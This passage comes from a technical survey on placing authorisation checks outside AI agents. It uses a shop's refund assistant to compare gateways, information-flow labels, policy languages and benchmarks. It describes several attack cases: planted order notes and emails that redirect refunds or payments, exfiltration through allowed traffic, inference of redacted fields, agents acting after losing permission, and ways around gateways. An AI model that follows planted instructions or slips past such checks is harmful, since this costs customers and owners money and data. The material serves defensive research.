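At least one authorisation check should run outside the model, at the resource it protects, and should use the shop's own records and an identity that the model cannot set or change.

The harness should take the customer's account number from the login session and attach it outside the arguments that the model writes. If the account number were an argument to `refund`, the model would fill it in, and a stranger who misled the model about who the customer was could pass the ownership check. The check still depends on the login, so someone who has taken over the owner's account will pass it.

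Checks by models can still be useful if the second premise is true, because a separate model may catch many of the first one's mistakes. But a customer who can retry needs to get past the check only once. The third premise holds for ownership, dates and amounts, but it has exceptions, such as whether a kettle broke in transit.

The Frontier Model Forum also advises against relying on detection alone. It recommends fixed controls outside the agent's reasoning loop that nobody can override by manipulating the agent's context. It still sees a role for classifiers as a complement, because fixed controls alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness.

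### When the backend has no record of the task

The most serious objection is that the service beside the resource may have too little information. For example, it would accept an email change caused by a seller's note, because it has no record that the customer asked only about a kettle.

Surapani and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a check close to the resource has more power to stop an action, but less information about the task, than a check close to the model. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and text in one invitation leads the assistant to propose emailing private data to an outside address.

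A check on the email tool's arguments can identify the recipient as an outsider, but can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an outside address, so without more information it has to allow all such messages or block them all. Only the software that coordinates the agent's steps has a record of both the user's request and the invitation's influence, but if a message bypasses that software, only the email service can refuse it. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system needs checks in several layers.

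*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. It places some rules at both a gateway and the server that controls Kubernetes. The gateway can block a call earlier and with more context, but the agent cannot bypass the server.

For the shop, the account service should enforce what the customer may do, and a gateway with a record of the task's grant should enforce what the customer asked for. If the gateway wrongly allows an action, the damage stays within the customer's own permissions, but the customer can still lose the account if the action changes its email address.

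### The owner's maximum and the agent's narrower policy

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau et al., 2026) proposes Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE) to decide which rule wins when two layers disagree. The data owner writes a policy that sets the maximum any agent may do, and a second policy, for a particular agent, can only reduce that maximum.

Suppose the shop's finance team allows agents to refund up to $200, and the developers of the chat assistant set its limit at $100. The assistant can then refund up to $100. If the developers instead set its limit at $500, it can still refund only up to $200.

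Let T(S) be the set of exchanges that the owner's policy S allows, and T(S, A) the set that remains after adding the agent's policy A. An exchange includes both the call and the data that comes back. The design requires

T(S, A) ⊆ T(S).

The backend credential, C, sets a separate limit. Every exchange that takes place must belong to T(C) ∩ T(S, A), so a permissive policy can't give the agent anything its credential doesn't cover.

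OBPE runs at a gateway that handles each call in stages:

1. The platform attaches the agent's identity outside the call's arguments, so the agent can't choose a more generous policy.
2. A connector translates the call into an operation on a particular kind of resource.
3. The gateway refuses the call unless an owner's rule permits it. Either policy can then tighten the answer to "deny" or hold the call for an outside decision.
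4. If the call may proceed, the gateway can narrow it, for example by limiting a search to one project.
5. When the data comes back, the gateway removes forbidden records and fields before the model receives the rest.

Unlike a yes-or-no check, the last stage can remove part of a record. If an order record includes a customer's card details, the gateway can remove them and still let the assistant read the delivery date.

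Millstone and colleagues tested this on 71 tasks with simulated versions of Jira, which tracks work on projects, and ServiceNow, which manages support requests. They counted a security failure if protected data reached the model's context, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. The rates below cover four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5:

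| Result | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work completed safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

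With rules in the prompt, the models disclosed far less protected data in their answers but still read it almost as often. A check on the agent's final reply has a similar weakness. When Millstone and colleagues had another model review Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies, the failure rate was 58.6%, compared with 0.0% for OBPE. By the time the reviewer received a reply, the agent had already received the data and made any forbidden change.

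Some groups of related tasks had more variants than others. When the researchers weighted each group equally, OBPE reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points compared with rules in the prompt (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). This is smaller than the difference in the table but still large.

The fall in fulfilled tasks is partly intentional. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for something that the policy denied or held, so an agent that followed the policy could fulfil at most 83%. But agents fulfilled the task in only 71.7% of attempts where the gateway was meant to narrow the call or remove data and then allow it. Only five tasks should have passed unchanged, too few to estimate how often OBPE would interfere with ordinary work.

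As with Uppala's filter, the near-zero failure rate largely follows from the design, since the gateway removed the fields that the test counted as protected. The researchers also work for Redpanda Data, which has its own production version of OBPE. The remaining leaks are more informative because they show that an agent can still infer information the gateway removes from a response. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full system, an agent worked out a protected email address from information it was allowed to read. In another trial, an agent learned about a hidden field from the number of records its searches returned.

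### Calls that go around the gateway

A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) lists several kinds of calls that may bypass it, including direct web requests, raw database connections, local file access and shell commands. A refund assistant with three fixed tools has few ways around the gateway, but a coding agent that can run arbitrary programs has many.

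*Mandato* has the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway's own identity, so a request that comes straight from the agent fails even if it is otherwise valid. *Bounded Agents* also uses a gateway that refuses calls when it can't complete its checks, but keeps the backend's own authorisation in place behind it. The drawback of failing closed is that an outage at the gateway would stop the shop's assistant from paying any refunds.

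*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) measured how much confinement adds to a gateway. In its design, ZTAC, a coding agent has to ask a broker for every file, program and network connection. Commey ran 74 scripted attacks, assuming the attacker already had full control of the agent. With the broker alone, 12 attacks succeeded, including all 10 in which the agent's process acted without asking the broker. When the operating system also blocked the agent from reaching anything but the broker, two attacks succeeded, and the system held another 14 for a person to review.

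Both successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to a destination the policy allowed. The broker correctly approved the destination, but its content scan did not detect the secret.

### Checking the real target

A check can also approve one action while the system carries out another. Suppose the assistant requests a refund on "the customer's latest order". The check finds order 1042 and approves the refund. Before the payment runs, the customer places another order. If the payment code looks up "latest order" again, it refunds the new order, which the check never approved.

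Commey calls the phrase "latest order" a name and the order it refers to an object. ZTAC identifies the object, decides whether the agent may act on it, and checks at the moment of use that the object is still the same. In the shop, the gateway would replace "latest order" with 1042 before deciding, and the payment code would receive only the number.

This matters most for coding agents, because one file can have several names and an agent may be able to change what a name refers to. In Commey's tests, a list of permitted tools and commands stopped only 8 of the 74 attacks. Adding a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) like those in current coding agents raised this to 18. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 legitimate operations, with eight requests for human approval, but it completed only four of seven longer workflows.

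Commey wrote both the defence and the attacks, which may favour the defence, but the attacks reproduced the mechanisms of 10 publicly disclosed incidents. None of these attacks succeeded against ZTAC. ZTAC was also harder to build than the principle suggests. Commey found eight flaws in the system during the work, and seven were the kind of gap between names and objects that ZTAC was meant to close.

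The facts behind an approval can change before the action runs, even if the target stays the same. If telephone staff refund order 1042 just after the gateway approves the assistant's request, the customer could receive the money twice. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, argues that the final check should happen in the same indivisible operation as the change itself. A database can do this by confirming that an order has no earlier refund and recording the new one in a single transaction. If one system holds the permission and another holds the resource, the first can issue a short-lived reservation for one exact action, which the second uses up when it makes the change.

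Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security flaws that developers had fixed in three agent products. In 12, an approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, an approval could still be used after the facts behind it had changed.

In one experiment, an agent lost its permission to publish code after obtaining it. A service that checked only whether the code and its destination were unchanged accepted all 12 resulting releases, while one that also rechecked the permission accepted none. With the stricter check, the agent went on to publish to a test environment, for which it had separate permission, in 11 of 12 cases where it received no warning, so the check didn't stop the work.

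Telling the model about a change helps but doesn't replace the authorisation check. Across five models, prompt notices prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by three of them but fewer by the other two. Without a notice, all five usually went ahead with the action, even when they had a tool that could have revealed the change.

### Who writes the rules

Someone has to write precise rules for every check outside the model. The shop already has to write a refund policy for staff and customers, but a phrase such as "refunds within 30 days" doesn't specify whether the count starts at purchase or delivery. Staff can ask a colleague when a case comes up, but whoever codes the check has to settle the question in advance.

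Software can find some mistakes in the rules, such as two rules that contradict each other, but it can't establish that $200 is the right limit. Millstone and colleagues make the data's owner responsible for choosing the limit, and acknowledge that OBPE will enforce it even if it is wrong.

The gateway also needs an accurate description of each tool. To remove card details from an order record, for example, it has to identify the field that contains them. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, in which only 234 declared the structure of their output. Someone has to describe the others and update the descriptions when the tools change.

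This work is a reason to start with the few operations that could do the most damage. In the shop, that would mean enforcing ownership, dates and amounts in `refund` before writing detailed rules for `find_order`. Leaving the rules in the prompt would not make them any less ambiguous.

If the system refuses any request without a matching rule, the shop can easily notice some missing rules because honest customers complain. It has to look for overly broad rules itself, since those produce no complaints.

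### Testing a placement

Zhou and Zhang recommend that tests distinguish forbidden calls the system blocked, forbidden calls it carried out, and permitted work it wrongly refused. They also recommend measuring forbidden effects that remain possible even though no test run caused them.

The number of blocked calls means little on its own, because a gateway that blocked no forbidden refunds in a month may have received none, or the refunds may have bypassed it. Commey's tests therefore checked files, service logs and other records for the attack's effect instead of relying on the broker's replies. The equivalent check in the shop is whether money left the account. Measuring how often the gateway wrongly refuses work requires legitimate requests from honest customers, including unusual requests.

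The last measure is the hardest, because a well-behaved model can hide a weak check. If the model never proposes the stranger's refund, a gateway that would have allowed it gets a perfect score. A more persuasive stranger or a different model could still expose the weakness.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by running the defence on calls that the agent never made, so the model under test doesn't have to produce any of them. For each task in an existing benchmark, Ajar starts with the sequence of calls that completes it. At each point in that sequence, the defence has to allow or deny some calls that the task needs and others that it doesn't, such as a call to the right tool with the wrong account.

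The main score, leakage, gives more weight to more harmful calls:

leakage = Σ w(c)·a(c) / Σ w(c)

Both sums cover the unnecessary calls. The value a(c) is 1 if the defence allows call c and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w(c) ranges from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or affects other people. A second score, sufficiency, is the share of necessary calls that the defence allows. Without it, a defence could get a perfect leakage score by refusing everything.

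Suppose a customer asks for $45 back on order 1042. Three possible checks would give these answers to three unnecessary calls:

| Unnecessary call | Weight | Check on the tool's name | Check on the order's owner | Check on the task's grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up another of the customer's orders | 1 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Refund $45 on a stranger's order | 27 | Allow | Deny | Deny |
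| Refund $200 on order 1042 | 27 | Allow | Allow | Deny |
| **Leakage** | | **100%** | **51%** | **2%** |

All three checks allow the refund that the customer wants, so an ordinary test with a well-behaved model wouldn't distinguish them.

Sharma and colleagues ran five defences on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo. Two had leakage scores within 0.009 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but the share of tasks the agent completed differed by 37 percentage points. Another kept leakage down partly by refusing calls that the agent was entitled to make for the task. Leakage also varied with the model that made the decisions, and it changed when the researchers repeated the same questions. A defence that relies on a model therefore needs repeated tests, while fixed code should give the same answer to the same facts.

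The weights are a judgement, and a different scale could change the ranking. Ajar also tests only a sample of the possible calls, and it checks only the defence's answers to them, so a gateway could have zero leakage even if a shell command could reach the payment service directly. Finding such a gap requires tests like Commey's, which attempt actions without going through the broker and remove one protection at a time to show what each contributes.

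Sampling can reveal that a forbidden effect is still possible, but it can't show that no forbidden effects are possible. To rule them all out, a shop would have to compare everything its controls allow with everything its policy allows, which is the condition Zhou and Zhang set out for credentials. They explain that software can check this automatically if the policy and the tools' effects have simple enough formal descriptions and nothing can act outside the controls. A refund tool that takes an order number and an amount could plausibly meet those requirements, but a general-purpose shell would be much harder to describe.

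## Rules that take account of task, history and data

A list of permitted tools can't limit the refund assistant to order 1042, or count what the customer has already received this month. It can't require a manager's approval to come before a payment, or distinguish an email address that the customer typed from one that a seller planted in an order note. Each of these limits requires facts beyond the tool's name:

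| Kind of rule | Example in the shop | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| On arguments | Refund only order 1042, and at most $45 | The values in the call |
| On history | Refund no more than $300 a month, and more than $200 at once only after a manager agrees | A record of earlier events |
| On data | Change the account's email address only to one the customer supplied | The origin of each value |
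| On procedure | Identify the customer, check the order and ask for confirmation before paying | The stage the conversation has reached |

Researchers have built systems for all four kinds of rule, mostly to stop indirect prompt injection. Their tests usually assume an honest user and a dishonest outsider, like the seller with the order note.

### Rules on arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a small policy language for tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. For the broken kettle, a rule might be:

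`allow refund when order = 1042 and amount <= 45`

Ordinary code compares every proposed call with the rules. It applies the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and blocks any call that matches neither. After blocking a call, it can end the task, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can try something else.

The right conditions vary by task, so Progent has a language model write the first rules from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. If a customer asks for a refund on "my kettle", the first rules might allow only `find_order`. Once the agent has found the order, the model could propose adding the rule above. A poisoned order note could also lead the model to propose a rule that allows a $500 refund.

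Progent therefore compares the old rules, P, with the proposed ones, P′. Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the new rules allow nothing that the old ones didn't, and they take effect immediately. Any other change counts as an expansion and requires approval. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, makes the comparison by searching for a call that P′ allows and P does not. Replacing order 1042 with order 1043 is an expansion, even though the number of permitted calls stays the same.

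On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 6.8% to 0.5% for an agent using Claude Sonnet 4, and from 39.9% to 1.0% for one using the older GPT-4o. These results don't test the approval step, because the researchers had the system accept every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The protection came from a model that mostly did not write the rules an attacker wanted. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the updates were expansions.

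An attacker can also leave the tool alone and change a single value. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a $100 bill, and planted text supplies a different account number. The tool and the amount are exactly what the user wanted. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, address this by separating permission to use a tool from permission to choose its sensitive arguments. Each argument belongs to one of three classes:

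- An attested value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- A derived value must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool, during the same session.
- The agent can choose a free value, such as the wording of a message.

In the shop, a rule could require an attested order number and an amount derived from the price field that `find_order` returns. An amount taken from the seller's note would then fail the check, even though the note is in the same order record.

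ToolFence also limits when the agent may make a call and how many times. To find out what each restriction contributes, Li and colleagues applied them cumulatively to 285 unauthorised calls:

| Restrictions in force | Additional calls blocked | Calls still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 31 | 254 |
| Tool and source of values | 23 | 231 |
| Tool, source and stage of the task | 113 | 118 |
| Tool, source, stage and number of uses | 113 | 5 |

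The researchers added many wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test themselves, so the table doesn't show how common each kind of attack is, but it does show that each restriction stops calls the others miss. None of the restrictions blocked a legitimate call. The five remaining calls all came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. No check on where a value came from can catch this, because the user supplied the value.

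### Rules on history

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which records every message, tool call and result as an event. It links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it, and checks the agent's next action against rules about these events. The rules use Datalog, a logic language designed for querying databases. The shop's rule on large refunds could look like this:

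`Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Over200(a), not ManagerApproved(a).`

FORGE denies action *a* if it is a refund, it exceeds $200 and no manager has approved it. Datalog rules can also refer to themselves, which lets them follow an influence through any number of steps:

`Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).`
`Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).`

The first line marks untrusted input, such as the seller's note, as tainted. The second extends the mark to anything that depends on a tainted event. If the note influenced a message, and the message led to a refund, the refund is tainted too, and another rule can then block it.

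In one test, several agents assessed whether certain drugs were linked to health problems. The rules required an agent to register with a supervisor before reading official US drug labels, and an approval from an earlier session didn't count. The agents read labels without approval 40 times in 15 runs when FORGE was off, but never when it was on, and all 15 conclusions were still correct. FORGE increased the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mainly because agents had to register and try again after a refusal.

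These rules work only if the event record is complete. A missing link could hide the note's influence, while an unnecessary one could block a legitimate refund. FORGE risks unnecessary links rather than missing ones by treating everything a model writes as dependent on the whole conversation the model received.

*Bounded Agents* uses a simpler kind of history. It forbids listed combinations of actions in the same session, such as reading confidential documents and sending a message outside the company. Its tests inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the results did not depend on the model resisting the attack. In AgentDojo, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100%, depending on the type of work, to zero. The share of tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Some loss is inevitable because such rules also block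 legitimate work that combines the same actions.

### Two refunds at the same time

A spending limit can fail even when the rule is right and every check applies it correctly. Suppose a customer who has had no refunds this month opens two conversations and requests $200 in each, on two different orders. Neither refund needs a manager, but together they would exceed the $300 monthly limit. If the software reads the total, decides and pays in separate steps, this can happen:

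| Step | First conversation | Second conversation | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a total of $0 and allows $200 | | $0 |
| 2 | | Reads a total of $0 and allows $200 | $0 |
| 3 | Pays $200 | | $200 |
| 4 | | Pays $200 | $400 |

The customer receives $100 too much, and ten simultaneous conversations could yield $2,000. Tests that send one request at a time would miss the problem. Checking again just before payment isn't enough, because both conversations could repeat the check before either payment goes through.

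The remedy is the same as for two refunds on one order: the software has to check the limit and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Let *paid* be the customer's completed refunds this month and *held* the money reserved for refunds in progress. For a new refund of *x* dollars, the database performs this as a single operation that no other request can interrupt:

if paid + held + x ≤ 300, add x to held; otherwise refuse.

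For the first request, the total is 0 + 0 + 200 = 200, so the database reserves $200. For the second, the total is 0 + 200 + 200 = 400, so the request fails. When the first payment goes through, its $200 moves from *held* to *paid*.

ToolFence does the same with the number of times an agent may use a permission. It reserves a use before the call runs and gives it back only after confirming that the call did not take effect. If a payment request times out, the reservation remains until the system confirms whether the payment went through. An honest customer may have to wait for another refund, but releasing the reservation too early could let a retry pay twice.

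The total must also cover every way the customer can receive money. ToolFence issues its permissions for one task, and the budgets in *Bounded Agents* apply to one session, so two conversations could each start with a full allowance. FORGE's event links wouldn't solve this on their own, because two simultaneous refunds don't influence each other and neither is part of the other's history. A per-customer limit has to use a total from the shop's payment records.

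### Rules on data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to restrict what the data may influence and where it may go. Fides, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels each value with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text that combines the two.

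Suppose the shop's owner has a second assistant for paying suppliers, with the tools `read_email` and `pay`. The owner asks it to pay the courier $120 and quote the invoice number from the courier's latest email. An attacker has sent an email, apparently from the courier, that gives a new bank account. With Fides, the payment could work like this:

1. The owner's request is trusted, so the assistant may use the courier and the $120 that it names.
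2. `read_email` returns untrusted text. Fides stores this text in a variable, and the assistant's model receives only the variable's name.
3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the invoice number into another variable. The number keeps the untrusted label.
4. The assistant proposes a payment to the courier's account on file, with the invoice number as the reference.
5. The rule for `pay` requires a trusted payee and amount but accepts an untrusted reference, so the payment goes through.

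If the assistant proposes the account number from the email as the payee, the number keeps its untrusted label and the check blocks the payment. If the assistant's model reads the email directly, everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, so the check would block even a payment to the right account. Hiding the email from the model therefore helps the assistant finish the job as well as protecting the owner's money.

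The isolated model can also return an answer of a restricted type, such as yes or no. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might let such an answer influence an important action, because an attacker can control only one bit of information. This prevents the attacker from supplying an account number, but if the question is whether the shop should pay a refund, the attacker can still get the refund by changing the answer to yes.

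CaMeL separates instructions and data more strictly. As Li and colleagues describe it, one model plans the task from the user's request, and an isolated model processes untrusted content. A custom interpreter runs the plan and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. In the courier example, the email could supply a value for a step already in the plan, but it couldn't add a second payment. The interpreter could also refuse the payment if the payee came from the email.

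Neither approach can verify whether the courier has changed banks. A strict rule blocks the new account in either case, and the owner has to confirm it some other way. The labels also don't stop every leak. Costa and colleagues explain that Fides restricts direct flows of data, but an observer may still learn something from the agent's choice of tools.

### What the protection costs

Two sets of AgentDojo tests make it possible to compare different rules on the same model. In each row, the first figure is for the agent without the rules:

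| Rules | Model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Time compared with no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 1.6 times |
| CaMeL | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 43.1% | 13.0 times |
| FORGE with its own rules | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 1.3 times |
| FORGE with Fides's rules | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% | 1.7 times |

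The first two rows come from ToolFence and the last two from FORGE, so each paper compares its own design with a competitor's. The GPT-4o attack rates are mainly of historical interest.

Agents fail so many tasks under Fides's rules because the rules block any consequential action once untrusted text is in the agent's context. FORGE's rules check whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. However, Palumbo and colleagues ran both sets of rules on AgentDojo's standard agent, which, unlike Fides, doesn't hide untrusted text in variables. In tests by Costa and colleagues with rules enforced, agents that hid the text completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1 than agents with a basic design, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

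ToolFence had a perfect score on AgentDojo but not on AgentLAB, a harder test in which attackers spread their instructions across several records. There, ToolFence cut the attack success rate against Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining successful attacks to agents accepting false options that looked like legitimate next steps, and to the reviewing model granting permissions that were too broad.

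### Company rules turned into gates

Customer-service policies often describe a procedure. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a model to turn such a policy into a graph with a condition at each step. For a refund, the steps might be to identify the customer, look up the order, check the date, ask for confirmation and authorise the payment.

Before the agent answers each customer message, a separate verifier model works through the graph from the last saved position. It stops at the first unmet condition and sends the agent an instruction for the next step. The verifier accepts the customer's word for a choice or consent, but it accepts facts such as an order date only from a tool.

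PolicyGuide should help against customers who invent facts. Kang and colleagues tested it with CRAFT, Nakash and colleagues' system of simulated dishonest airline customers. CRAFT got a GPT 5.4 agent to take the forbidden action in 20.0% of runs without a guard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide, or about 16 and 7 runs out of 80. CRAFT succeeded far more often against GPT-4o in the original study, so newer models may already resist much of this pressure, although the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

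PolicyGuide also helped the agent serve honest customers. The share of tasks that the agent completed on all four attempts rose from 46.0% to 62.0% in airline support, from 59.6% to 61.4% in retail and from 19.3% to 61.4% in telecom. In telecom, PolicyGuide may largely have compensated for a weak starting point, since the best published agents already pass more than 98% of the tasks. Palumbo and colleagues left telecom out of their own tests for that reason.

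The separate verifier appears to matter. Putting the graph in the agent's own instructions, without a verifier, lowered the four-attempt score on 40 retail tasks from 57.5% to 35.0%. Using a verifier with the original policy text instead of the graph left the score at 57.5%, and the full system raised it to 72.5%.

PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation. Its gate blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that ignores the guidance can make the change by immediately repeating the call. The system therefore relies on the agent's cooperation and doesn't enforce the policy on a hijacked agent.

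FORGE can enforce many of the same rules in code. Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline and retail policies into Datalog and tested three models. GPT-5.2's four-attempt airline score rose from 34.0% to 62.0%, while the cost per conversation rose only from 11.2 to 11.4 cents. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 76.0% to 68.0%. Across the three models, nearly all of the airline improvement came from the 33 of 150 task-model combinations in which FORGE blocked at least one call. FORGE sent the agent an explanation with each refusal, so the agent could correct its mistake and continue.

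Code seems better for rules about particular tool calls, because it takes little compute and the agent can't ignore it. PolicyGuide can cover steps that involve no tool call, such as telling a customer to restart a phone before changing a setting.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds its gates from tool descriptions, example tasks and past failures instead of a company's policy document. A model drafts the rules, and a solver tests them against safety requirements before anyone uses them. For each requirement A, the solver searches for a case that satisfies

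Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v).

Here r is a possible description of a tool call, and Domain(r) means that r is valid. P(r, v) means that the rules give that call the decision v, and ¬A(r, v) means that this decision breaks the requirement. For the shop, the requirement might be that the assistant never pays an amount taken from an order note. If the solver finds a valid description whose decision breaks the requirement, the model revises the rules. If there is none, the requirement holds for every description the system can express.

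When the agent proposes a tool call, ordinary code fills in the facts it can establish, such as the tool's name and any outstanding approval. A model fills in other facts, such as whether an argument came from the user. The fixed rules then determine whether the call may run.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must follow some legitimate instructions from third parties. With ActGov, the rate of successful attacks on DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from 8.6% to 0.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 76.7% to 60.0%. The rules in this test came from other cases in the same benchmark, and people had reviewed them. With rules developed on AgentDojo instead, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks. A business that adds new tools or services should therefore expect to revise the rules.

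### Three sources of rules

The shop could write the rules itself, have a model derive them from each customer's request, or require a signed record of the operation that the customer wants. The differences are clearest with a vague request and with a task that changes for a good reason:

| Source | "Please sort out my broken kettle" | The customer wants a replacement, but it is out of stock |
|---|---|---|
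| Written by the shop | Allow any remedy to which the customer is entitled | Already allow a refund |
| Derived from the request | Allow the remedies that the model thinks the customer meant | May need an expansion to allow a refund |
| Signed record | Allows the remedies listed in the record | Needs a new record unless the first one lists a refund |

Rules written by the shop handle both cases smoothly because they are broad. But they don't depend on what this customer asked for, so the seller's note could cause a refund that the customer is entitled to but doesn't want.

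A model can write narrower rules for each request. It should do this before the agent reads anything untrusted, so that a planted instruction can't influence the rules. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows this order. A model uses the user's request and trusted tool descriptions to write a contract that lists what the agent may and must do, where it may get missing values and how to verify the result. Ordinary code checks the contract before the task begins.

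The contract can leave blanks for facts not yet known. If a user asks an agent to send a report to the project's owner, the contract can allow one message and specify which search must supply the recipient. The search result fills the blank but can't add a second recipient or another action. None of the 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against TraceGrant, and agents completed the user's task in 77.3% of the attacked runs. Liao and colleagues assume that the field supplying the recipient is genuine, so an attacker who can edit the owner's name in the project records could still redirect the report.

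Placeholders for missing values don't help when the request doesn't specify the remedy. Allowing every remedy gives a hijacked agent more options, but if the model allows only its best guess, such as a replacement, it may block the refund that the customer wanted. Asking the customer would settle this but add one more message.

Updating the rules midway through a task is harder when the reason for the change doesn't come from the user. A customer who writes "I'd rather have a refund" has made a new request, and the model can derive new rules from it. But a notice that a kettle is out of stock arrives in a tool result, and a false notice could arrive the same way. Progent requires approval before expanding the agent's permissions in response. ToolFence sends the proposed expansion to an isolated reviewing model, which can make mistakes.

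The results on AgentDyn suggest that this is a serious weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 21.7% of ordinary tasks under Progent and 76.7% without a defence. An adapted version of CaMeL completed none. On AgentDojo, where the tasks are more predictable, the score was 81.6% with Progent and 87.8% without a defence. A competitor ran these tests, and the adaptation may have made CaMeL look worse, but the difference between the benchmarks fits the design of these systems, which rely on the first request to determine most of what the agent will need to do.

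In *Bounded Agents*, the person or system that starts a session declares the task in a signed record. The record lists the permitted types of action, the resources they may affect and any prohibitions. The agent's model doesn't infer any of this and can't change it later. In the tests with inserted attack calls, checking actions against the declared task reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that manipulated data or settings from 90.5% to 12.1%. Broadly defined action types allow more attacks, because a harmful action may be of the same type as one the task needs.

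The signature proves that nobody has altered the record, but not that the record matches what the customer meant. For example, the shop's software could guess that "sort out my kettle" means the customer wants a refund, and sign a permission for one. Signed records work better for requests that are already precise, such as a form on which the customer selects "refund", order 1042 and $45. Each later change needs a new signature, which would be tedious for small changes but reasonable for a payment to a new account.

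### Why the customer can't write the only rules

Rules derived from a request limit the agent to what the user asked for, but they don't establish that the user is entitled to it. If a stranger requests a refund on order 1042, a model that accurately turns the request into a rule will write `allow refund when order = 1042`. Shi and colleagues explicitly assume that the user is benign, and ToolFence, ActGov and TraceGrant likewise treat the user's request as trusted. That assumption is reasonable for a personal assistant, but a public refund assistant also serves dishonest customers.

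The shop therefore needs its own rules on ownership, dates and amounts, and should use the request only to narrow them. Progent supports both permanent rules and task rules, but it uses the task rules only for calls that the permanent rules neither allow nor forbid. If the shop writes a permanent rule that says "allow refunds up to $200", a task rule that limits this refund to $45 has no effect. The shop should instead write "forbid refunds over $200" and leave permission for smaller refunds to the task rules.

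Under Shi and colleagues' definitions, no task rule can permit a call that the permanent rules explicitly forbid. But a task rule can allow a call that the permanent rules don't mention, even though the permanent rules alone would block it by default. Shi and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to state that adding task rules can never allow a call outside the set that the permanent rules allow.

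### How a reliable check can still go wrong

Like OBPE, these systems enforce a mistaken rule just as they would a correct one. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a model translating a policy into Datalog may omit a clause, misstate a condition or invent a rule. They recommend checking that every requirement in the policy has a matching rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy. ActGov's solver tests the rules only against written requirements, so if nobody wrote that a customer can't receive two refunds on the same order, the solver won't check for that case.

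An action can also satisfy every rule and still be a bad choice. Shi and colleagues describe an attacker who persuades an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid options. If a customer asks for "a good replacement kettle under $50", a seller could plant false praise in a product description. The agent would then buy a permitted item at a permitted price, so rules on the tool, the amount and the number of purchases would not block it.

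When a model supplies the facts that a rule depends on, its mistakes can make the decision wrong. If ActGov's model labels an account number as coming from the user when it came from an attacker's email, the solver's proof is still valid and the code applies the rule correctly, but the payment goes to the attacker. PolicyGuide can fail in the same way if its verifier wrongly decides that a customer has confirmed a refund. Restricting the model to a few possible labels makes its errors easier to measure, but doesn't prevent them.

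Some information is unreliable even when the system records it perfectly. One of FORGE's airline rules depends on the reason the customer gives for cancelling a flight. FORGE can establish what reason the customer gave and refuse the cancellation if it doesn't qualify, but a customer who has read the policy can give a qualifying reason even if it isn't true.

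## Approval by a person

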